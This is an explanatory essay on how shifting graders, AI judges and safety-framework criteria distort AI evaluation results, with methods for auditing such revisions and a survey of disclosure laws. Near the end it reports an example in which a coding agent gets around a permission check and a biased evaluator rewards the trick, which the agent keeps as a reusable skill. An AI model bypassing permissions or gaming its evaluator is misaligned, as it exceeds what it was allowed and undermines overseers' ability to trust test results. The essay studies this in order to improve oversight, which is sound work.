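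None of this was visible in the site-wide rejection rate. Voters rejected both answers 19.4 percent of the time in May 2023 and 20.6 percent in August 2024, even though the models had improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against an average one from May 2023.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

Comparisons over time can go wrong even if no grader's standards change, because some graders are stricter than others and the mix of graders changes. In the working paper *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 recordings of real job interviews that the AI agent Zara conducted for the recruitment company micro1 between March and August 2026. Reviewers checked nine aspects of each interview, including delays, sound quality and frozen video. Reviewer A worked on every batch of recordings, while Reviewer B joined on 21 May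 and scored about half of each batch from then on.

Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

y = θ + γ + ε

Here θ is how reliable the agent was in that batch, γ is the reviewer's severity, with lower values for stricter reviewers, and ε is everything particular to that interview, including chance. Reviewer B scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A did. When B takes on half of A's work, the average score drops by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent performs as before.

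That almost hid the agent's progress. From 9 May to 10 August, its score rose by 0.48 standard deviations after adjustment for the reviewers, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the adjusted trend was 0.102 standard deviations a month, while the raw trend was almost zero, at 0.002. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, showed a trend of 0.124. Support tickets provide some independent evidence of improvement, since tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues.

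Reviewer B was stricter than A on some aspects but not on others. B scored the agent 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on delays, where a reviewer has to decide how long a pause is too long, but the two agreed on whether the video had frozen. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A. Adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would correct the overall average but leave errors in the individual aspects, and micro1's engineers might then fix the wrong thing.

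Zhang and Esposito could measure the gap only because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches. If B had replaced A completely on 21 May, nobody could have told whether the reviewer was stricter or the agent was worse. They therefore recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater on every batch. Their adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant, but the gap between A and B varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, without a clear trend. A bigger worry is that both reviewers might have drifted together, as the Arena voters seem to have done. The adjusted scores would then be wrong even though the gap stayed the same. Having both reviewers rescore a few old recordings every month would test this.

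### Telling a changed system from a changed AI judge

Companies that run AI products often use another AI model to grade the answers, because it costs far less than human reviewers. Updating the grading model amounts to replacing the reviewer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, covers five version updates, all of which changed how severely the model graded. Some made it harsher and others more lenient, even between successive versions from the same family. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 with the same prompts and score threshold. The new judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, and 59 percent of the proposals selected as the top 30 percent changed.

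When a product's scores fall after such an update, its developers need to know whether the product or the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. At regular intervals, such as after every fifth new answer, the current judge rescores a random anchor. Changes to the product cannot affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human scores, the judge must have changed.

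With the judge's score y and the human score h both on a scale from 0 to 1, Li defines the gap as

g = (y − h + 1)/2

The gap is 0.5 when the two agree and lower when the judge is harsher than the human. Before monitoring starts, the developers calculate the average gap over all the anchors, g₀. They then run an e-process, a running total of evidence that works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The total starts at 1. After each anchor, they multiply it by

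e = 1 + λ(g₀ − g)

to test whether the judge has become harsher. A second total, with the sign in front of λ reversed, tests whether it has become more lenient. The stake λ may depend only on earlier results, and Li caps it so that the total can never fall below zero.

If the judge has not changed, the gap averages g₀, so the bets neither win nor lose on average. Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the total ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how often anyone checks it. A product with R scoring criteria needs 2R totals, one for each criterion in each direction. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below α, Li sets the alarm at 2R/α. For five criteria and a 10 percent chance, that is 10/0.1 = 100.

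Suppose the judge and the humans used to agree on average, so g₀ is 0.5, and an update makes the judge 0.15 harsher. The average gap falls to 0.425. With a stake of 1, each typical anchor multiplies the total by 1.075, and the total passes 100 after 64 anchors. At one anchor for every five new answers, that takes 320 answers. If the judge becomes only 0.05 harsher, the total passes 100 after 187 anchors, or 935 answers. Real scores vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the growth further.

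A more common approach is to run an ordinary significance test at the 5 percent level after every new anchor, but each additional test increases the chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, this approach raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs in which nothing changed, compared with 3 percent for the e-process.

A separate e-process monitors the product's own scores and raises an alarm if quality falls. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of answers after the product alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the product alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm comes later than that, the verdict is that the product got worse.

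Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. One set of streams contained answers from AI assistants and the other contained summaries. The table shows how often the method correctly reported a changed judge. In half the runs in the last three rows, the product got worse at the same time.

| Change to the judge | Anchors | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
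| New model version, slightly more lenient | 200, one every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Instructions to grade more strictly | 200, one every 5 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Artificial drop of 0.25 in its scores | 200, one every 5 items | 120 of 120 | 114 of 120 |
| Artificial drop of 0.25 in its scores | 50, one every 20 items | 22 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

The unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash was an easier test than it appears, because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge was unlikely to set it off. The stricter instructions are a better test, and with them the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 240 runs. It failed badly when there were few anchors, because the harsh scores set off the product alarm long before enough anchors had been scored to show that the judge had changed.

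Li acknowledges several limits. When the judge and the product change together, the method reports only the change in the judge, so developers have to repair the judge and then check the product again. The anchors cover all topics at once, so they may not reveal that the judge has become stricter on only one topic, such as computer code. The method also depends on the human scores still representing the right standard.

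The formula can also miss a judge's failure because it responds only to the average gap. If a new judge gave every anchor the same score, equal to the old judge's average, the total would tend not to grow even though the judge could no longer tell good answers from bad. The Mistral update came close to this failure. Developers who use anchors should also check whether the judge still ranks the anchors in roughly the order that people do.

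### When a moved standard is an improvement

A grader who applies the criteria differently may have understood the intent better. The participant who was unsure about "Nike" had found a gap in the hashtag rule, and any answer would make the rule clearer.

Something similar happened at micro1, which also had reviewers score an unreleased version of its agent. Between the spring and late June 2026, the average overall impression of that version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while its scores on the nine-part checklist barely moved. Engineers were working on how the agent reconnected after a dropped call, and they may have broken something that the checklist did not cover, in which case the checklist needed a new item. Almost all these scores came from a single reviewer, so a change in that person's mood or standard could also explain the drop. With only the checklist scores, micro1 would have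 had almost no sign of a problem.

The two participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" are harder to defend. They changed the rule after seeing what the model produced, much as the F-35 programme proposed a lower turning requirement after measuring how the aircraft turned. The looser rule could still be right. If a person will read the list and can ignore a stray item, "most" may be good enough, but if software will turn every item into a link, it probably isn't. A good reason for the change would be about how people will use the answers, and it would still apply if the model had done better.

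The Arena voters may also have had good reasons. People who rely on AI for more demanding work need better answers, and a satisfaction score should reflect that. It would still be wrong to conclude that the frozen models had deteriorated. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing two measures, one against a fixed standard and one against what users currently want.

Even an improved standard makes grades inconsistent if the grader applies it only from partway through. Teachers who revise a marking scheme after reading half the essays can regrade the first half, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that people who grade AI outputs do the same. One of their participants instead kept to the old standard to stay consistent, which makes the grades comparable but leaves some that the grader disagrees with.

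Li recommends having people rescore the anchor sets from time to time. If people come to understand the intent better, some of the old human scores will be wrong, and a judge that has improved may set off the alarm. Developers should also keep the old scores, because the difference between the old and new scores shows how far the human standard has moved. They will need to know this before rescoring any older system with the new judge.

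## How to audit a revision

An auditor can rescore old answers under the revised criteria to find out how much of a new result comes from the system and how much from the revision. Developers can similarly have an AI judge rescore old answers to tell whether the judge has changed.

Engineers already do a related check, the configuration audit, which compares a finished product with the documents that define it. NASA's software handbook describes a functional audit, which compares test results with the approved requirements, and a physical audit, which compares the product itself with the approved design. The auditors should have no direct responsibility for the software, and they check samples instead of every record. NASA lists these audits among the lessons of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a probe it lost in 1999 after a contractor's software supplied data in the wrong units.

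An auditor of a revision has to examine the approved documents as well as the product. A configuration audit alone would not have caught the Army's change to its body armour test, because the Army had approved the amended solicitation, the testers measured dents at the point of aim as the solicitation specified, and eight designs met its requirements.

### The procedure

The auditor starts by fixing a baseline: the requirements, criteria, thresholds, test procedures and ground rules in force on a date before anyone had seen results. For the Army's plates, that means the solicitation and test plans from before the first shots in February 2008. The auditor should save a copy of every document and note the version of the scoring software and of any AI judge. A version name alone is not enough, because METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" covers two different calculations. If two documents from the baseline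 date conflict, both belong in the baseline. NASA's audits also check for entries still marked "to be determined". Anyone who fills one in after seeing the results can choose the value that gives the verdict they want.

Next, the auditor writes down the purpose of each criterion and the evidence linking the criterion to that purpose. It helps to ask what would go wrong if the system just missed the threshold. The answer is clear for the F-35B's take-off limit, because an aircraft that needs more deck than the Marines can provide cannot take off with its full load. The altitude in the F-35A's original range calculation had no published explanation, so an auditor could not answer the question for that criterion.

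Then the auditor makes a marked-up comparison of the versions, which reveals changes in wording but not in what testers do. Obsolete used one to find the commitment that Anthropic had dropped in 2025. To find changes in what testers do, the auditor can check the formal test documents against the test data, which is one of the audit tasks NASA lists. At Aberdeen, the recorded dent depths alone would have revealed the rounding. Gaps in a series of run numbers can point to discarded runs. The auditor should also watch some of the tests and ask the testers how they handle unclear cases.

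A random sample can easily miss a rare practice. If testers bent a rule in 5 percent of the records, an auditor who draws 50 records has an 8 percent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of seeing no affected record. If they bent it in 1 percent, the chance is about 60 percent. Reading every result close to the threshold is more efficient, because those are the only results a small change can flip.

The next step is to score the new system under both the old and new rules, and to do the same for the system it replaces if the data survive. Rescoring recorded results is better than running the tests again, because a second run can come out differently by chance. If a revision contains several changes, the auditor should score the effect of each one alone and of all of them together. Measuring only one change can mislead if another offsets it, as the laser scanner may have offset the rounding in the Army's second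 round. Four changes give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of old and new rules, which a computer can score quickly if the raw data are available.

To learn how the revision came about, which double scoring does not show, the auditor draws up a timeline of who proposed the change, who approved it, when they did so, and which results each of them had seen by then. Minutes, emails and logs of who opened which results file are better evidence than later recollections. In the remdesivir trial, access logs might have confirmed that the statisticians had seen no outcome data when they proposed the change.

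Finally, the auditor states whether each system's verdict would have been different under the baseline. The verdict may be the same, the system may pass only under the new rules or only under the old ones, or there may not be enough evidence to tell. The auditor should keep this statement separate from any opinion on whether the revision was justified. NASA's auditors grade their findings as major or minor by extent and effect. By that measure, a revision that changes a verdict is major even if it was justified.

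An auditor with no stake in the product still needs help from people who know it well. The Army's first round of armour tests suffered because it lacked such people. NASA suggests holding an audit before releasing a revised baseline, when the old test still exists and scoring the system on both the old and new tests takes little extra work.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company's policy classifies a model as dangerous if it solves at least 50 percent of a set of 100 hacking tasks. Under the old rule, the model gets two attempts at each task, and success on either one counts. The company then decides to count only the first attempt, perhaps because a real attacker would rarely get a second chance, and leaves the threshold at 50 percent. It tests model A before the revision and model B after it. An auditor later rescores both models from the saved attempts:

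| | Old rule (either attempt) | New rule (first attempt only) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 31% |
| Model B | 58% | 46% |

The company has published 40 percent for A and 46 percent for B. A reader would conclude that B is slightly more capable than A and still below the danger threshold. But B scored 58 percent under the old rule, which would have put it over the threshold.

The reported rise of 6 points combines the effect of a better model with the effect of a stricter scoring rule. The auditor can separate them by changing one at a time. Changing the model first and then the rule gives

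(58 − 40) + (46 − 58) = 18 − 12 = 6

Changing the rule first and then the model gives

(31 − 40) + (46 − 31) = −9 + 15 = 6

So changing the model added 18 points and the new rule removed 12, or changing the model added 15 and the new rule removed 9. Both splits are correct. They differ because the revision lowers B's score more than A's. A solved 9 tasks only on the second attempt, and B solved 12 that way. Those 3 extra tasks count toward B's improvement under the old rule but not under the new one. If the revision had lowered both scores by the same number of points, the two splits would agree.

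Choosing the split that fits the question is usually more useful than averaging the splits. Someone who wants to know how far the company has moved by the standard in its original promise needs the 18-point figure. An analyst who wants a single figure can use the averages, +16.5 and −10.5, but +16.5 is not the improvement under either rule.

The company could have adjusted the threshold along with the rule. If the relationship between old and new scores is roughly a straight line between the two models, an old score of 50 percent corresponds to

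31 + 15 × (10/18) ≈ 39 percent

under the new rule, and B's 46 percent is well above that. Two models are a thin basis for such a conversion, so the company should rescore as many as it can. It might reply that it had always meant the 50 percent to apply to first attempts. In that case it should produce a document that says so from before B's results.

B's score of 58 percent is also subject to chance. With 100 tasks, its standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 68 percent, so B's true success rate could be below 50. This uncertainty about B's ability doesn't change the revision's effect on the recorded results, which was to remove exactly 12 successes. If the company had instead tested B under the new rule on 100 fresh tasks, the difference between the two scores would have had a margin of error of about 14 points either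 way, and chance alone could have produced a 12-point drop.

### Do the revisions all favour passing?

A single revision may happen to help a product, but when one revision after another does so, chance becomes a poor explanation. Suppose each change is equally likely to make passing easier or harder, and no change affects another. The probability that all eight of eight changes make it easier is

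(1/2)⁸ = 1/256

or about 0.4 percent. The probability that at least seven of the eight do is 9/256, or 3.5 percent, and for at least six it is 14 percent.

These figures are valid only if the changes are independent, and changes within one revision often share a reason. If the eight came in three packages, each with a single reason behind it, there were really three coin tosses, and the probability that all favour passing is 1/8. Even the possibility of a shared reason matters a great deal. If there is a 20 percent chance that one reason pushed all eight changes in the same direction, the probability becomes

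0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/256 ≈ 10 percent

The changes may share a good reason. A company that wrote cautious rules before it knew much about a danger might relax most of them as it learned more. An auditor could then rule out chance but would have no evidence of bad faith.

It can also be hard to decide which direction a change goes in. An auditor who distrusts the company may count doubtful cases as lenient. If each change has a 70 percent chance of being counted that way, the probability of eight out of eight is 0.7⁸, or 6 percent, even if the changes are random. The choice of which changes to count matters too. Of six main changes in OpenAI's 2025 framework, four were looser and two stricter. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least four of the six would be looser 34 percent of the time. Adding the higher threshold for AI research makes it five out of seven, and the figure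 falls to 23 percent. Neither result is evidence of bias, especially since all the changes came in one revision.

To limit these problems, two people should classify the changes separately, working from a complete list and without knowing the test results. Where the data allow, they should determine the direction of each change by double scoring instead of by reading the text. They should also assess the size of each change. A company that tightened seven trivial rules but relaxed the one that decides most verdicts would look more careful in a simple count.

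### When the old test is hard to use

A test is saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum. The old rule for interpreting scores still applies to these systems. If 50 percent counted as dangerous, a model that scores 98 percent has crossed the threshold, and the company should say so before it replaces the test. If the company used low scores only to rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with its AI research tasks, it can no longer use the test to rule out that danger for a model that scores 98 percent. A saturated test is also poor at comparing strong models, because models that score 97 and 98 percent can differ greatly in ability. The auditor can estimate how scores on the old test correspond to scores on its replacement by using weaker models that score in the middle range on both, but the correspondence may not hold for stronger models.

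Sometimes an auditor can't apply the old rule in full because the company has retired the model or lost some of the data, but may still be able to calculate upper and lower limits for the old score. Suppose the company in the example kept both of B's attempts for only 70 of the 100 tasks. B solved 32 of those on the first attempt and 9 more on the second, which makes 41 under the old rule. For the other 30 tasks, only the first attempts survive, with 14 successes and 16 failures. The 14 successes also count under the old rule, and B might have solved none, some or all of the other 16 on a second attempt. Its old score was therefore between 55 and 71 percent, which is above the threshold throughout that range.

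If a criterion's intent is vague, the auditor may not know which reading to apply. The auditor can list the plausible readings, score the system under each, and report whether the verdict depends on the choice, but should not pick a favourite. The verdict did depend on the reading for Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, where judging by the pace of progress gave a different answer from judging by staff productivity. A company can prevent some of this confusion by giving an example in advance of a result that would cross the threshold.

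Companies also have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A detailed public test of a model's help with biological weapons might help someone build one, and models can learn the answers to any public test during training. An auditor can work on the company's premises and publish only the old and new scores. The company can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing its tests and scoring rules on the baseline date. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but changing even one character produces a different hash. An auditor who later receives the file can therefore check that it is the original. The hash does not prove that the company followed its scoring rules.

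Criteria that never change have a different weakness, because developers learn how to satisfy them. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, discuss AI systems that help improve themselves while an evaluator decides which changes to keep. They call changes in the criteria "evaluator drift", but note that a fixed evaluator with a bias also distorts the selection. In one example, a coding agent finds a way around a permission check. If the evaluator rewards finished tasks and ignores permissions, the agent gets a high score, saves the trick as a reusable skill, and may pass it on to later models. Although every version passes the same test, passing becomes weaker evidence of safety over time.

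Revising a biased evaluator can reinforce its blind spots if developers base the revision on outputs it has already selected. Gong and colleagues recommend recording changes to the evaluator as part of the system's configuration and testing accepted updates independently. For an auditor, this means keeping the frozen test for comparison and adding new tasks of similar difficulty that the developers have not seen. If a model's score rises from 60 to 90 percent on the frozen test but only from 60 to 65 percent on new tasks, most of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the test.

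### What companies must disclose by law

An auditor inside the company can follow the whole procedure, while outsiders depend largely on what the company publishes. Three US states now have laws on what companies must publish, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing one core template. The duties below apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

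California's SB 53 came first. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that includes how they define and assess danger thresholds. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same rules on framework changes as SB 53.

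Neither law requires an independent audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, that date was chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three laws that requires an audit.

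The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. These are the duties on framework changes:

| | Regular review | After a change | Dates |
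|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | At least once a year | If the change is material, publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | At least once a year | As in California | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | At least once a year | As in California | Framework duties from 1 January 2028; yearly audit from that date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later |
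| EU code of practice | At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework | For any update, add a changelog that explains how and why, with a version number and date; give the EU's AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the update | Rules apply from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The EU code is the strictest of the four on small changes, because it requires a changelog entry for every update. Its periodic assessment must also list any cases where the company did not follow its framework, with the reasons. However, the five-day rule gives access to the AI Office, not to the public. METR (2025) outlines a company framework based on the code, with separate sections for what triggers a reassessment, what the reassessment covers, and the changelog.

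None of the state laws defines a material modification to a framework, so the company is the first to decide whether a change is material. Anthropic called the May 2025 change to its security standard minor, so under a law like California's it might have decided that it didn't have to justify the change. Even if it had considered the change material, the 30-day deadline would have fallen 22 days after the release of Claude Opus 4.

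The fines may also encourage companies to revise their frameworks. In New York and Illinois, a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that relaxes the framework first and publishes a justification on time has complied, so a company that expects to miss a requirement has a legal reason to rewrite it. However, for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is a weak incentive to comply or to rewrite. The laws also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which restricts how a company may describe a change but does not prevent the change.

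The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same limitation as an engineering configuration audit, because it does not require a comparison with the previous framework. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its current framework. But the Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, so a careful auditor might be able to do some double scoring.

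The Act also has rules to keep the auditor independent. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The company can insist that the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so readers could see whether the auditor had looked at the scoring rules.

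### Trackers, outside reviews and what remains hidden

Outsiders can begin with the change logs that Anthropic, OpenAI and METR publish. OpenAI's list of changes for its 2025 framework was incomplete, so they still need to compare the full texts. They can also save dated copies of a company's web pages to help find edits that no log mentions.

AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policy documents, stores texts with the dates they were proposed and enacted, which helps in tracking changes to the legal duties themselves. Its copies are unofficial and may omit footnotes and tables. This is a serious gap for an audit, since Anthropic's change to its security standard was in a footnote.

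Outside reviews of compliance are still rare and mostly depend on the company's consent. METR's work at Anthropic comes close to one, although Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. In the EU, the Commission can now demand information and access to models. Employees may also know about practices that nobody has written down. Illinois protects safety staff who report a violation of the Act or a serious danger to the public, and requires large developers to let them report anonymously within the company. An unannounced change in how testers count successes might be neither a violation nor a serious danger.

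The state laws do not require a company to publish its detailed scoring rules, or the score a new model would have received under the old ones. A company can change the number of attempts per task, the instructions to graders, or how much evidence it needs before declaring that a model has reached a threshold, without changing the text of its framework. An Illinois auditor may see all this, but the company can redact trade secrets from the published report, and any of the auditor's working papers that reach the state are exempt from public records requests. The laws also do not require a company to disclose what results people had seen when they decided on a revision.

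The company in the invented example could appear to have met its disclosure duties by publishing scores of 40 percent for model A and 46 percent for model B, along with an honest justification for counting only first attempts. An attorney general might argue that the comparison was misleading, but would first have to find out that B had scored 58 percent under the old rule.
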